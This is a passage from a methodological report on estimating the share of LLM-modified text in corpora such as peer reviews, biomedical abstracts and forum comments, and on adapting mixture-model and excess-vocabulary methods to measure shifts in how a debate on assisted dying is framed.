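In the experiments above, the researchers knew which texts an LLM had written or edited, but forum users rarely say whether they used one. Studying whether LLMs have affected a forum's framing therefore requires estimating the LLM-modified share, the fraction of comments or sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed.

### Why a share is easier to estimate than authorship

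Suppose a forum has 2,000 comments on assisted dying, and an LLM wrote 500 of them. The word "crucial" appears in 2 percent of human comments and 20 percent of LLM comments. That makes 30 human and 100 LLM comments, or 6.5 percent of the total. A researcher who knows the two rates, but not who wrote what, can work back to the share:

LLM share = (6.5 − 2) / (20 − 2) = 25 percent

This is the same formula that corrected the proportions from a frame detector, but the detector is now a single word. The word is too inaccurate to label individual comments, because it misses 400 of the 500 LLM comments and 30 of the 130 comments it picks out are by people. The estimated share is still right because both error rates are known. A larger corpus reduces chance variation, so the 95 percent interval is about 6 points either side with 2,000 comments, compared with about 19 points with 200. Using more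 words as detectors also narrows the interval. A larger corpus doesn't correct the estimate if the two error rates are wrong.

Labelling each text can also harm particular groups of writers. In the dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) tested seven widely used detectors on essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. The detectors classed more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. A forum study that deleted every comment a detector flagged could lose many non-native speakers, along with any frames they use more than others do.

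### The mixture model

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, extended this reasoning to many words at once. They treated a corpus as a mixture. If P(x) is the probability that a person would write text x, Q(x) is the probability that an LLM would, and α is the LLM share, then the probability of finding x in the corpus is:

(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

They developed the method on peer reviews, in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference. It works as follows:

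1. Collect a human reference corpus. Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR from before ChatGPT.
2. Build an LLM reference corpus by giving an LLM the same task. They gave GPT-4 the papers and asked it for reviews.
3. Count how often each word occurs in each reference corpus. They counted the share of sentences that contained each adjective and left out technical terms.
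4. Calculate P(x) for each sentence by multiplying the human rate of every adjective it contains by one minus the human rate of every adjective it lacks. Do the same with the LLM rates for Q(x).
5. Find the value of α that makes the whole corpus most probable.

The fifth step uses the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the texts:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

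Suppose the researcher also counts "awful", which appears in 10 percent of human comments and 2 percent of LLM comments. There are now four kinds of comment, depending on which of the two words they contain. The probability that a human comment contains "crucial" but not "awful" is 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.018.

| Words in the comment | P | Q | Comments in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.882 | 0.784 | 1,715 |
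| Only "crucial" | 0.018 | 0.196 | 125 |
| Only "awful" | 0.098 | 0.016 | 155 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.004 | 5 |

The log-likelihood, using natural logarithms, is −1,108.6 at α = 0, −1,036.6 at α = 0.25 and −1,065.8 at α = 0.50. It peaks at the true share, 0.25, even though 392 of the 500 LLM comments contain neither word.

Multiplying the rates assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true of real writing. Liang and colleagues therefore tested the method on mixtures of LLM reviews and human reviews from before ChatGPT, varying the LLM share from 0 to 25 percent. They had not used any of these reviews to estimate the rates. For ICLR, the estimate was 1.6 percent when the true share was 0, 10.5 percent when it was 10, and 23.3 percent when it was 25. The largest error was 1.7 percentage points for ICLR, 1.9 for NeurIPS (another machine learning conference), and 2.4 for CoRL (a robotics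 conference).

Two ready-made detectors failed the same test. One classed about 99 percent of sentences as AI-generated, whatever the true share, and the other almost none. A BERT classifier trained on the same reviews did better, but it estimated 18.8 percent when the true share was 25. This comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, because Liang and colleagues counted its labels without correcting for its error rates. The correction would have brought the ICLR figure to almost exactly 25 percent. But correcting the NeurIPS figure with the ICLR error rates gives only 18 percent when the true share is 25, whereas the word-based mixture model gave 24.1. The mixture model's advantage is therefore that its rates transferred better to another conference.

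### Estimates for peer reviews

Liang and colleagues then applied the method to reviews written after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the estimated percentage of LLM-modified sentences. The last four columns divide the post-release reviews by when they arrived and how similar they were to other reviews of the same paper.

| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After | More than 3 days before the deadline | Within 3 days of the deadline | Least similar | Most similar |
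|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 11.6 |
| CoRL 2023 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| EMNLP 2023 | – | 16.9 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 12.8 | 19.6 |

EMNLP is a conference on language processing, so its reviewers may have been quicker to try LLMs. In reviews for *Nature* and 14 related journals, the estimate rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 percent, a change within the method's error.

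Reviewers who submit late may use an LLM because they are short of time, or they may be more inclined to use one anyway. Liang and colleagues measured similarity by embedding each paper's reviews and comparing those closest to their average with those furthest from it. The closest reviews had a higher LLM share at every conference. A shared LLM style could explain this, even if the reviews raised different points.

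The estimates depend on several choices that the confidence intervals don't account for. The ICLR interval of plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, for example, covers only sampling variation. The EMNLP estimate is 16.9 percent when based on adjectives, but with other parts of speech it ranges from 11.7 percent for adverbs to 25.5 percent for nouns. Adjectives gave the most accurate results in validation, which is a reason to prefer the estimate based on them.

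The estimate also depends on the LLM reference corpus. When Liang and colleagues built this corpus with GPT-3.5 and tested it on text by GPT-4, they overestimated the share of LLM-modified text by up to 5.4 percentage points. Using a different prompt led them to underestimate it by up to 3.9 points. They advise choosing the model that people most likely used at the time.

### What counts as modified

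Liang and colleagues wanted to detect substantial changes, beyond spelling and grammar corrections. To check that the method ignored light editing, they had ChatGPT proofread reviews written before ChatGPT's release. The estimated share of modified text rose by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. They also had an LLM reduce human reviews to outlines and expand those into full prose. When these expanded reviews made up 25 percent of a mixture, the estimate was between 20.5 and 22.7 percent.

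If a reviewer thinks of every criticism and has an LLM write it up, the review counts much the same as one the LLM wrote from scratch. The same applies to a forum user who supplies the frame and has an LLM help with the prose, so the share of text that LLMs modified doesn't measure the share of frames that came from LLMs.

It also matters whether the estimate is a share of sentences or of texts. If LLMs modified 10 percent of the sentences in a corpus, they could have modified every sentence in one text out of ten, or one sentence out of ten in every text.

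### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database, published between 2010 and 2024, without using an LLM reference corpus. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year, drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022, and extended it to 2024. The excess is the observed share minus this expected share. In 2024, the word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is so rare that its excess amounted to few abstracts.

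The excess is a lower bound on the LLM share, as the mixture formula shows:

observed rate − human rate = α × (LLM rate − human rate)

The difference in brackets is at most 1, so the excess is at most α, and often far less. In the forum example, "crucial" appears in 6.5 percent of comments instead of 2 percent, an excess of 4.5 points, but the true share, α, is 25 percent.

Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set gives a higher bound. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024.

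Word use also changes for other reasons, so they ran the same calculation on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess of more than one point. In 2020–2022, words such as "pandemic" did, and nearly all the words with excess use in those years described the subject matter. In 2024, the words with excess use were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, which makes LLM editing a much more plausible cause than a new research topic. On a forum, it would similarly be safer to ignore words that might have become common because of a court case or a change in the law.

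The two methods rely on different assumptions.

| | Mixture model | Excess vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Texts required | Human texts from before LLMs, and LLM texts like those in the corpus | Several years of texts from before LLMs |
| Assumption about people | They still use words at the rates in the human reference corpus | Their word use would have followed its earlier trend |
| Assumption about LLMs | The reference corpus matches the models and prompts people used | LLMs use the chosen words more often than people do |
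| Result | An estimate of the share | A lower bound on the share |

A poorly chosen LLM reference corpus can make the mixture estimate too high or too low. Two teams that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18 and 35 percent. The estimates differed largely because the teams used different prompts and models. The excess vocabulary method avoids this problem, but its lower bound may be too low to be useful.

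### How a lower bound became 89 percent

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to close the gap between the bound and the true share. They analysed the full texts of 1.19 million open-access papers published between 2017 and 2025. They used 379 marker words, the style words that Kobak and colleagues had found in excess in 2024, and projected the words' expected rates from 2018–2022.

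The first improvement is to divide the excess by the largest value it could have. An LLM rate can't exceed 1, so:

α ≥ (observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts instead of the expected 33 percent. The excess is 17 percentage points, and the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent.

The second is to choose a set of words broad enough that nearly every LLM-edited text contains at least one of them. The LLM rate is then close to 1, and the bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors and kept the highest bound, which they treat as an estimate. It was 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers for December 2025, and 53 and 77 percent for all of 2025.

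The formula can also be read as the relative fall in the share of papers that contain no marker words. If 20 percent of papers would have had none without LLMs and only 5 percent do, the share has fallen by three-quarters, so the estimate is 75 percent. The other 80 percent would have contained a marker word anyway, so they provide no evidence. The estimate assumes that LLM use is as common among them as among the 20 percent.

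Holzwarth and colleagues' figures suggest that the papers without marker words came disproportionately from countries where authors now seem to use LLMs more. In 2022, 92 percent of papers from mostly English-speaking countries contained a marker word, compared with 79 percent from other countries. The estimates of LLM use for 2025, based on a smaller set of words, were 37 percent for the first group, 72 percent for the second and 68 percent for all papers together. Weighting the two groups by their numbers of papers would give an average of about 61 percent. The overall figure could therefore be several points too high, though the size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the paper counts used as weights cover 2017–2025 and the country estimates may be too low.

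Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But in the simulation, words occurred independently and human word use never changed. The test therefore confirms that the arithmetic works if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't check whether biomedical authors would have kept to the 2018–2022 trend.

The 89 percent figure also counts papers with any amount of LLM-assisted writing, and the median paper is 5,156 words long. When Holzwarth and colleagues took one random 255-word passage from each paper, the estimate for December 2025 was 40 percent. It was 68 percent for passages from the discussion section and 32 percent for passages from the methods. These figures could be too low, because a short passage may contain no marker words even if an LLM edited it. They are still a better guide to forum comments than the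 89 percent figure, because comments are usually closer in length to a passage than to a paper.

### Estimates for 2024 to 2026

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture model to 1.1 million papers. The estimated share of LLM-modified sentences was highest in computer science abstracts, where it rose from 2.4 percent in November 2022 to 22.5 percent in September 2024. For mathematics it reached only 7.7 percent. Validation errors stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

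The working paper *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) extended the excess-vocabulary method to Korean and to August 2026. Lee chose the marker words in half of the journals and measured their excess in the other half, to guard against picking words that had become more common by chance. Lee also ran a placebo test on years before ChatGPT, when the excess should have been zero, and found at most 2.9 points.

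In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She used Pangram, a commercial detector, to look for AI-written passages in papers from 13 major journals. The table compares these results with the others.

| Texts | Period | What the figure counts | Percentage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 22.5 | Liang and colleagues |
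| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Abstracts, from the excess | At least 13.5 | Kobak and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | Abstracts, from the adjusted excess | 68 | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | Papers with LLM-assisted writing anywhere | 89 | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Papers in 13 biomedical journals | 2025 | Papers with a passage classed as AI-written | 12.4 | Richard She |
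| Korean abstracts | January–August 2026 | Abstracts, from one word's excess | At least 16.1 | Lee |
| Korean abstracts | January–August 2026 | Abstracts, from a word set's excess | At least 33.0 | Lee |
| Korean abstracts | 2026 | Abstracts, from the adjusted excess | 72.1 | Lee |

The three Korean figures come from the same collection of abstracts, so most of the range from 16 to 72 percent is due to the method. The first two are bounds, and all three could be correct. But 72.1 percent depends on the assumption that nearly every LLM-processed abstract contains a marker word. Some of the excess may also reflect changes in what Korean researchers study. When Lee kept only words that three LLMs all classed as stylistic, the 33.0 percent bound fell to 14.7 percent.

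The difference between 12.4 and 89 percent has more to do with definitions. Pangram is designed to detect passages that an AI wrote, whereas marker words can also enter a paper when an LLM edits an author's draft. The estimates also cover different journals. Pangram detected almost no AI-written text in papers from 2021–2024, so it may be missing much of the editing that the word-based methods pick up.

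Surveys provide a rough check on the high estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 percent of respondents said they used LLMs to help with writing. That is compatible with their own figure of 77 percent of papers in 2025, but people who answer such surveys may use LLMs more than others do, and respondents may under-report their use.

The review estimates above are two to three years old. Abdulhai and colleagues' sample of ICLR 2026 reviews can't provide a newer estimate, because it was chosen to contain equal numbers of human and LLM-generated reviews.

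Liang found growing LLM use in consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases. The mixture model's validation error for the corporate releases was below 3.3 points. These texts are mostly formal, so their shares of LLM-modified text couldn't safely replace an estimate from the forum itself.

### Changing vocabularies

Both methods depend on a stable difference between human and LLM vocabulary, but LLMs and their users keep changing. Lee reports that Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became less common after people began to discuss it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less notorious words kept becoming more common. The word "advancement" also began to decline in late 2024. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025) suggests this may be because authors had started telling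 the models to avoid such clichés.

People may also adopt words from LLMs. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of podcasts and academic talks and found that after ChatGPT's release, words it favours became more common in spontaneous speech, which an LLM can't have edited. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct editing, but their argument gets weaker each year as people read more LLM text.

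Avoidance and adoption can produce the same data. Suppose "crucial" now appears in 4 percent of the forum's comments, and the old rates were 2 percent for people and 20 percent for the LLM. People may have doubled their own use of the word, with nobody using an LLM. Alternatively, an LLM may have written a quarter of the comments, and users deleted the word from half of the LLM comments that contained it (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4). The one-word mixture estimate is 11 percent in both cases, but the true share is 0 in the first and 25 percent in the second. The excess is 2 points in both, which is a valid lower bound on the true share in the second case but too high in the first.

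Combinations of words can help distinguish texts that an LLM modified from texts whose authors picked up LLM words. If people picked up these words one at a time, they would probably keep using their old expressions too. Lee found that 7.3 percent of Korean abstracts with a rising marker word contained one common older verb, compared with 12.7 percent of other abstracts. This looks more like whole texts changing style. But it would also happen if some authors had learned to write in that style themselves, in which case an LLM has influenced the text without modifying it.

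New models cause a further problem because they overuse different words. Lee found that English words typical of the 2024 models were becoming less common by 2026, as were their Korean counterparts. A researcher who kept the 2024 word list would tend to underestimate LLM use in 2026. With the mixture model, researchers can solve this by building a new LLM reference corpus for each period from the models and kinds of request common at the time. With excess vocabulary, they can choose new words for each period, which makes Lee's division of the journals into two halves more important.

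The human side is harder to update because few recent texts are known to have been written without an LLM. Researchers still have to extend trends that end in 2022, and the uncertainty grows with every year they add. A forum's membership may also have changed since then. If more non-native speakers have joined, for example, human word use could have shifted for reasons unrelated to LLMs. Comparing the same long-standing users over time would reduce this problem, but it would leave out newcomers, who may use LLMs at a different rate.

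## Adapting those estimates from words to frames

The LLM-modified share doesn't show whether LLMs have changed how a forum frames an issue. One could look for such a change by replacing words with frames in the two estimators. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate. One is easy to derive from the word-based methods, but it is untested and has some serious weaknesses.

### Frames in the mixture model

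Suppose coders find the personal-choice frame in 20 percent of a forum's comments from before ChatGPT, in 60 percent of reference comments that LLMs wrote, and in 28 percent of this year's comments. The calculation is the same as for the word "crucial":

LLM share = (28 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 20 percent

If the reference rates are known exactly, the standard error with 2,000 current comments is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 2,000) / 0.40, or about 2.5 percentage points. In practice the reference rates are also estimates, and if each comes from 500 comments, the standard error rises to about 4.5 points.

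A full list of frames gives several such comparisons. The percentages below are invented, and each comment has one frame.

| Frame | Human comments before ChatGPT | LLM reference comments | Current comments | LLM share from this frame alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | 20 | 60 | 28 | 20 |
| Suffering | 35 | 15 | 31 | 20 |
| Protection | 25 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Sanctity of life | 20 | 5 | 17 | 20 |

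To combine the frames, the researcher looks for the share α that makes the current counts most probable. If n(f) is the number of current comments with frame f, and p(f) and q(f) are the frame's rates in the human and LLM reference comments, the log-likelihood is:

L(α) = Σ n(f) log[(1 − α)p(f) + αq(f)]

It peaks at 0.20 here because the invented numbers fit the model perfectly. In real data the four estimates will differ. Small differences may be due to chance, but if the personal choice frame gave an estimate of 20 percent and the sanctity frame gave 60, the model would probably be wrong, perhaps because people had changed their own framing. The calculation also assumes that the frame labels are equally accurate for human and LLM comments.

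Questions under discussion could replace frames. The researcher would write a fixed list of questions, record which ones each comment answers, and treat each question like an adjective that a sentence either contains or lacks. But multiplying the rates, as the word-based model does, would be risky because a comment that answers "Whose decision is it?" will often answer "Can a dying patient choose freely?" as well. Treating each common combination of questions as its own category would be safer.

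### A lower bound from excess frames

The excess method needs no LLM reference comments. If the trend before ChatGPT pointed to 20 percent for the personal-choice frame and coders find 28 percent, the excess is 8 points, so LLMs must have affected at least 8 percent of comments. The sharper bound takes into account that a fifth of the comments would have had the frame anyway:

LLM share ≥ 0.08 / (1 − 0.20) = 10 percent

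LLMs can also make a frame less common. In the table, sanctity fell from 20 to 17 percent. Even if LLM comments never used that frame, they would have to make up at least 15 percent of the total (1 − 17/20) to cause this fall. This bound is closer to the true LLM share of 20 percent than the one from personal choice, although sanctity's rate changed by only 3 points.

Frames that were already declining before ChatGPT need a different projection. Kobak and colleagues never projected a word's rate below its last value before ChatGPT, which keeps their estimates of increases conservative. For a declining frame, the same rule would set the expected rate too high and make an ordinary decline look like an effect of LLMs.

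All these bounds hold only if LLM use caused the whole change, which is much less plausible for a frame than for a word such as "crucial", because frames are more like content words, which respond to events. In biomedical abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 6.9 percentage points for a set of four COVID words. A court ruling about a patient's right to choose could similarly add 8 points to the personal-choice frame.

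### Why frames are weaker evidence than words

Suppose such a ruling has raised people's own use of the personal-choice frame from 20 to 24 percent. If the frame still appears in 28 percent of current comments, the estimated LLM share is only (28 − 24) / (60 − 24), or about 11 percent. If people's use of "crucial" had also risen by a fifth, from 2 to 2.4 percent, the word-based estimate in the earlier example would have dropped only from 25 to 23 percent. The word-based estimate changes less because people rarely use "crucial", whereas they often use the personal-choice frame.

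The 40-point gap between people and LLMs is also generous. The closest real figures come from the peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues compared. An LLM chose up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review, and the percentages of reviews below are based on those choices.

| Criterion | Human reviews | LLM-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9 | 5.8 |
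| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The largest gap is about 8 points. If LLMs had written 20 percent of a new set of 2,000 reviews, an estimate based on criticism of clarity would have a standard error of about 9 points. If people had independently become one percentage point less likely to criticise clarity, the same observed rate would imply an LLM share of 9 percent instead of 20. Using all the criteria together would reduce the error from chance variation, but would not correct for changes in what reviewers care about.

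A short list of frames also makes the model harder to check. *Beyond Via* (2026) extends the word-based mixture to several LLMs and prompts, with a separate share for each pairing of the two. It can estimate this many shares because each additional word adds an equation. Four frames whose shares add up to 100 percent provide only three independent equations, so they can't support estimates for more than three kinds of LLM text. Estimating three would use all the equations, leaving none to test whether the model fits.

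Finally, many edits don't change the frame. If every user asked an LLM to reword a finished comment and it did only that, the LLM-modified share could be 100 percent with the frames unchanged. The mixture estimate would then be zero, which would correctly describe the framing but badly underestimate LLM use.

Combinations of frames might be more distinctive. If 3 percent of human comments and 40 percent of LLM comments discuss both autonomy and safeguards, a rise of a fifth in the human rate would lower an estimate of 20 percent only to about 19. Such combinations are plausible because Kim and colleagues found similar main arguments in essays by different models. But their results with diversified prompts show that a pattern can quickly disappear when users ask for something else.

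### More LLM text, or people adopting LLM frames?

If people read a lot of LLM-assisted comments, they may start to frame assisted dying the same way in comments they write themselves. Suppose an LLM modified a share α of the comments, and a share β of the remaining comments now follow the LLM mix of frames because their writers picked it up. The share of all comments that follow the LLM mix is:

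α + β − αβ

We can estimate only this total from frame data. The total is 20 percent if an LLM modified a fifth of the comments and nobody adopted the LLM mix. It is also 20 percent if nobody uses an LLM but a fifth of people's comments follow the LLM mix, or if α is 10 percent and β is about 11 percent. Coders would find the percentages in the table in all three cases. Checking whether the four frames agree wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the frames agree in each one.

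This is an instance of a general result. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a short proof that, if one component of a mixture is unknown, any share for the known component up to a certain maximum fits the data equally well. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains how to find that maximum, which is the smallest ratio of a category's frequency in the mixture to its frequency in the known component. In the example, the smallest ratio is 0.28/0.60, for personal choice, so the LLM share can be at most 47 percent.

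Without an assumption about how people now frame the issue, the current frame counts are compatible with any LLM share from 0 to 47 percent. A share of 47 percent is hard to believe, because it would mean that people have stopped using the personal-choice frame and that LLMs wrote every comment that uses it.

The maximum would equal the true share if LLMs used some frame that people never use, but no ordinary frame in a moral debate is like that. Some words come closer to meeting this condition. For "crucial", the maximum is 6.5/20, or 32.5 percent, compared with a true share of 25 percent. The minimum is still zero for words, because people can adopt them just as they can adopt frames.

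The distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether LLMs have narrowed a debate by any route, because they would count both the comments LLMs modified and the people LLMs influenced. But a successful campaign by a patients' group could move the frames in the same direction, and frame data alone wouldn't be enough to tell its effect from either kind of LLM influence.

### Measuring wording and frames separately

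A safer design is to estimate the LLM-modified share from wording, measure the frames separately, and then relate the two among comments that take the same stance on the same proposition. The estimate relies on wording because the frames don't show whether an LLM modified a comment.

The earlier forum example can show how this works. "Crucial" appears in 130 comments, 100 of them by the LLM, and is missing from 1,870, of which the LLM wrote 400. The researcher knows these numbers from the estimated share and the reference rates, without knowing who wrote any particular comment. Suppose coders find the personal-choice frame in 66 of the 130 comments and 534 of the 1,870. If L is the frame's rate in LLM comments and H its rate in human comments:

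100L + 30H = 66

400L + 1,470H = 534

The solution is L = 0.60 and H = 0.20, so people's own framing has stayed where it was before ChatGPT. An H of 0.24 would have meant that people were using the frame more often in their own comments, whether because of LLMs or the news. With only one marker word, the estimate of L has a standard error of about 6 points even if the LLM-modified share is known exactly. More marker words would make it more precise.

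The equations assume that comments containing the word "crucial" are no more likely to use the frame than comments without it, both among comments by people and among comments by LLMs. Researchers can test this on the two reference corpora. Words such as "autonomy" and "dignity" would fail the test and have to be removed from the list of markers. If they were kept, a rise in the personal-choice frame would by itself raise the estimated LLM share, and the two measures would be related by construction. Kobak and colleagues classified words as style or content without knowing the year in which each had become more common, and similar blinding would suit a forum study.

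People who pick up LLM wording and LLM frames together remain a problem, since their comments look like LLM comments on both measures.

Researchers can also compare changes across groups of comments. Suppose the estimated LLM share among supporters of legalisation rises from 5 to 10 percent in one forum and from 5 to 30 percent in another. Use of the personal-choice frame rises from 20 to 22 percent in the first and from 20 to 30 percent in the second. The second forum's LLM share rose by 20 percentage points more and its frame use by 8 points more, which is 0.4 points of frame use for each point of LLM share. This ratio is expected if LLM comments use the frame 40 percentage points more often than human ones. Because both forums saw the same news, comparing their changes removes the effect of any event that influenced them equally.

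Random errors in the LLM share make such a link look weaker than it is. With 200 comments per group, the 95 percent interval for the one-word estimate extended 19 points either side, nearly as much as the 20-point difference between these two forums. The groups therefore need to be large, or the estimates need to use many words.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses word-based estimates in a similar way, to measure LLM use in both papers and peer reviews and study how the two interact. It takes its reference rates from computer science abstracts and LLM paraphrases of them, and applies these rates to the reviews as well. Forum comments are much less like abstracts than reviews are, so a forum study would need its own reference rates.

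Evidence also suggests that wording can change without much else changing. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found that words associated with LLMs rose 82 percent above their earlier trend in engineering abstracts, while control words of the same register did not rise. The way authors assembled their articles stayed close to its trend. Cokyasar didn't measure frames and says the study can't establish the cause, but the result is a good reason not to infer a change in argument from a change in vocabulary.

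Control words have no exact counterpart among frames. When frame labels are exclusive, an increase in one frame's share reduces the share left for the others, so even the share of a frame that LLMs and people use equally often may change. A debate in which LLMs and people use similar frames would be a better control.

### Building LLM reference comments

A reference corpus that works for wording may be useless for frames. Liang describes the two-stage method, in which an LLM expands an outline of a human text, as a way to find out how the text would read if an LLM had written it with almost the same content. That isolates style, but it also keeps most of the writer's frames. If 22 percent of such texts used the personal-choice frame, compared with 20 percent of the originals, applying the mixture formula to the 28 percent in current comments would give an LLM share of 400 percent.

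For frames, the LLM has to be as free to add or drop considerations as it is in ordinary use. Abdulhai and colleagues observed how people used an LLM while writing essays. Some asked for ideas and arguments, or wrote an opening paragraph and had the LLM write the rest. Others had it expand their ideas, review a draft or write the whole essay. Of the 55 people with access, 12 refused to let it generate any of their text. The researchers based their revision prompts on these habits.

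A forum study could do something similar with comments from before ChatGPT. Finished comments are imperfect starting points, because people may give an LLM only a few notes, which leaves more of the framing to the model. It would be better to recruit forum users to write notes and drafts. The researcher would record each draft's proposition, stance and frames, then run it through the models people were using at the time, with several kinds of request. The results would be labeled by the same rules.

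The balance of requests matters a great deal, as these invented percentages show.

| Request to the LLM | Comments with the personal-choice frame | Share of LLM comments, first scenario | Share of LLM comments, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword my comment | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Expand my comment | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Write a comment for my side | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| All LLM comments | – | 60 percent use the frame | 45 percent use the frame |

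When the figure for current comments is 28 percent, the estimated LLM share is 20 percent in the first scenario and 32 percent in the second. The estimates differ only because the researcher assumes something different about what people ask for. Reporting the result for several plausible balances is more honest than picking one.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) documents an effect of this kind. GPT models revised 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT. Unsupported qualifications of the papers' claims stayed near the original level when the models only polished the text. They increased when the prompt asked for a revision that would hold up under review, and increased most when it named a reviewer's concerns. A further round of self-review added more. If requests can change how strongly a text asserts its conclusion, they could plausibly change its frames too.

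Each topic needs its own reference rate. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) measured how often news summaries were framed at all. About 53 percent of human-written summaries were framed in political news but 31 percent in health and science, and many larger LLMs exceeded the human rate in both. If a collection of human-written summaries went from an even split between these topics to 80 percent political news, its overall rate would rise from 42 to 49 percent with no change in how anyone wrote. With a single reference rate for all topics, that rise would look like a change in framing.

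An LLM may move a comment's stance towards neutrality, so researchers should label the stance of each reference comment both before and after the LLM's work. For the mixture estimate, they should group the reference comments by the later stance, because researchers can usually see only the stance a current comment displays. To learn what the LLM does to opponents' framing, they should group the same comments by the stance of the original draft.

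Before using the estimator, researchers can test it as Liang and colleagues tested theirs, on mixtures with a known LLM share. They should also run it on comments from several years before ChatGPT. An estimate well above zero in a year with a major court case would show how much such events can inflate it.

### Why the link may still not be causal

If comments with LLM wording use the personal-choice frame more often, that may be because people who use LLMs would have framed the issue that way anyway. In the peer reviews that Liang and colleagues studied, estimated LLM use was higher where reviewers reported low confidence, cited no scholarly work or didn't reply to authors. Forum users who are unsure may likewise prefer "it's a personal decision" to a difficult argument about safeguards, with or without an LLM.

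A writer's frame may also affect whether they use an LLM. Someone who wants to discuss safeguards may ask an LLM how they work in other countries, while someone describing a father's death may feel no need for help. LLM use would then appear to shift writers from suffering to protection, even if the LLM never changed anyone's frame.

Some LLM users are also harder to detect from their wording than others. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be quicker to notice and delete unnatural LLM words. Their LLM comments would then be counted as human, which would distort the comparison if native speakers also favour different frames.

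Following the same users over time controls for stable differences between people, but a user might still have started using an LLM and changed their view of the issue for the same reason. The evidence is more convincing when access to the tool depends on something outside the users' control.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case on the petition site Change.org. In October 2023, the site gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada full access to an AI tool that could draft a petition from a short description. Users in Australia got full access eleven weeks later. The study used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the changes in the first three countries with the change in Australia over the same weeks. Petition style had followed parallel trends in the two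 groups before the tool arrived, so Australia is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in the other three countries without it.

They compared petitions by whether the writers had access to the tool, not by whether its use was detected, because detectors may be biased. This comparison also doesn't depend on who chose to use the tool. Access raised the average cosine similarity between petitions by 0.056, from an earlier average of 0.240. But it also made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of 49 percent, so the added length could explain some of the extra similarity. Vocabulary and length also changed among people who wrote petitions both before and after they had access.

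Replacing the cosine with frame labels would make this a study of framing, if it compared petitions that take the same stance on the same proposition. Suppose access raised the share of petitions with a certain frame by 4 percentage points, and people used the tool for half of their petitions. If access affected only the petitions written with the tool, it raised the frame's share among those by about 8 points. Corpus and colleagues used a classifier trained for this tool to estimate that over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated. The calculation would therefore still depend on a detector, though the comparison between countries wouldn't.

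Such a study would measure the effect of one model with one hidden prompt over eleven weeks. It would also tend to miss people adopting LLM frames from what they read, because Australians could pick up the same frames from American petitions, which would shrink the difference between the countries.

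## Errors that arise when language models label frames in AI-influenced text

A framing study may use an LLM to label texts that LLMs have written or edited. If the annotator, whether a person or a model, makes different mistakes on LLM text than on human text, those mistakes can look like a change in how people frame the issue.

### How labelling errors can imitate convergence

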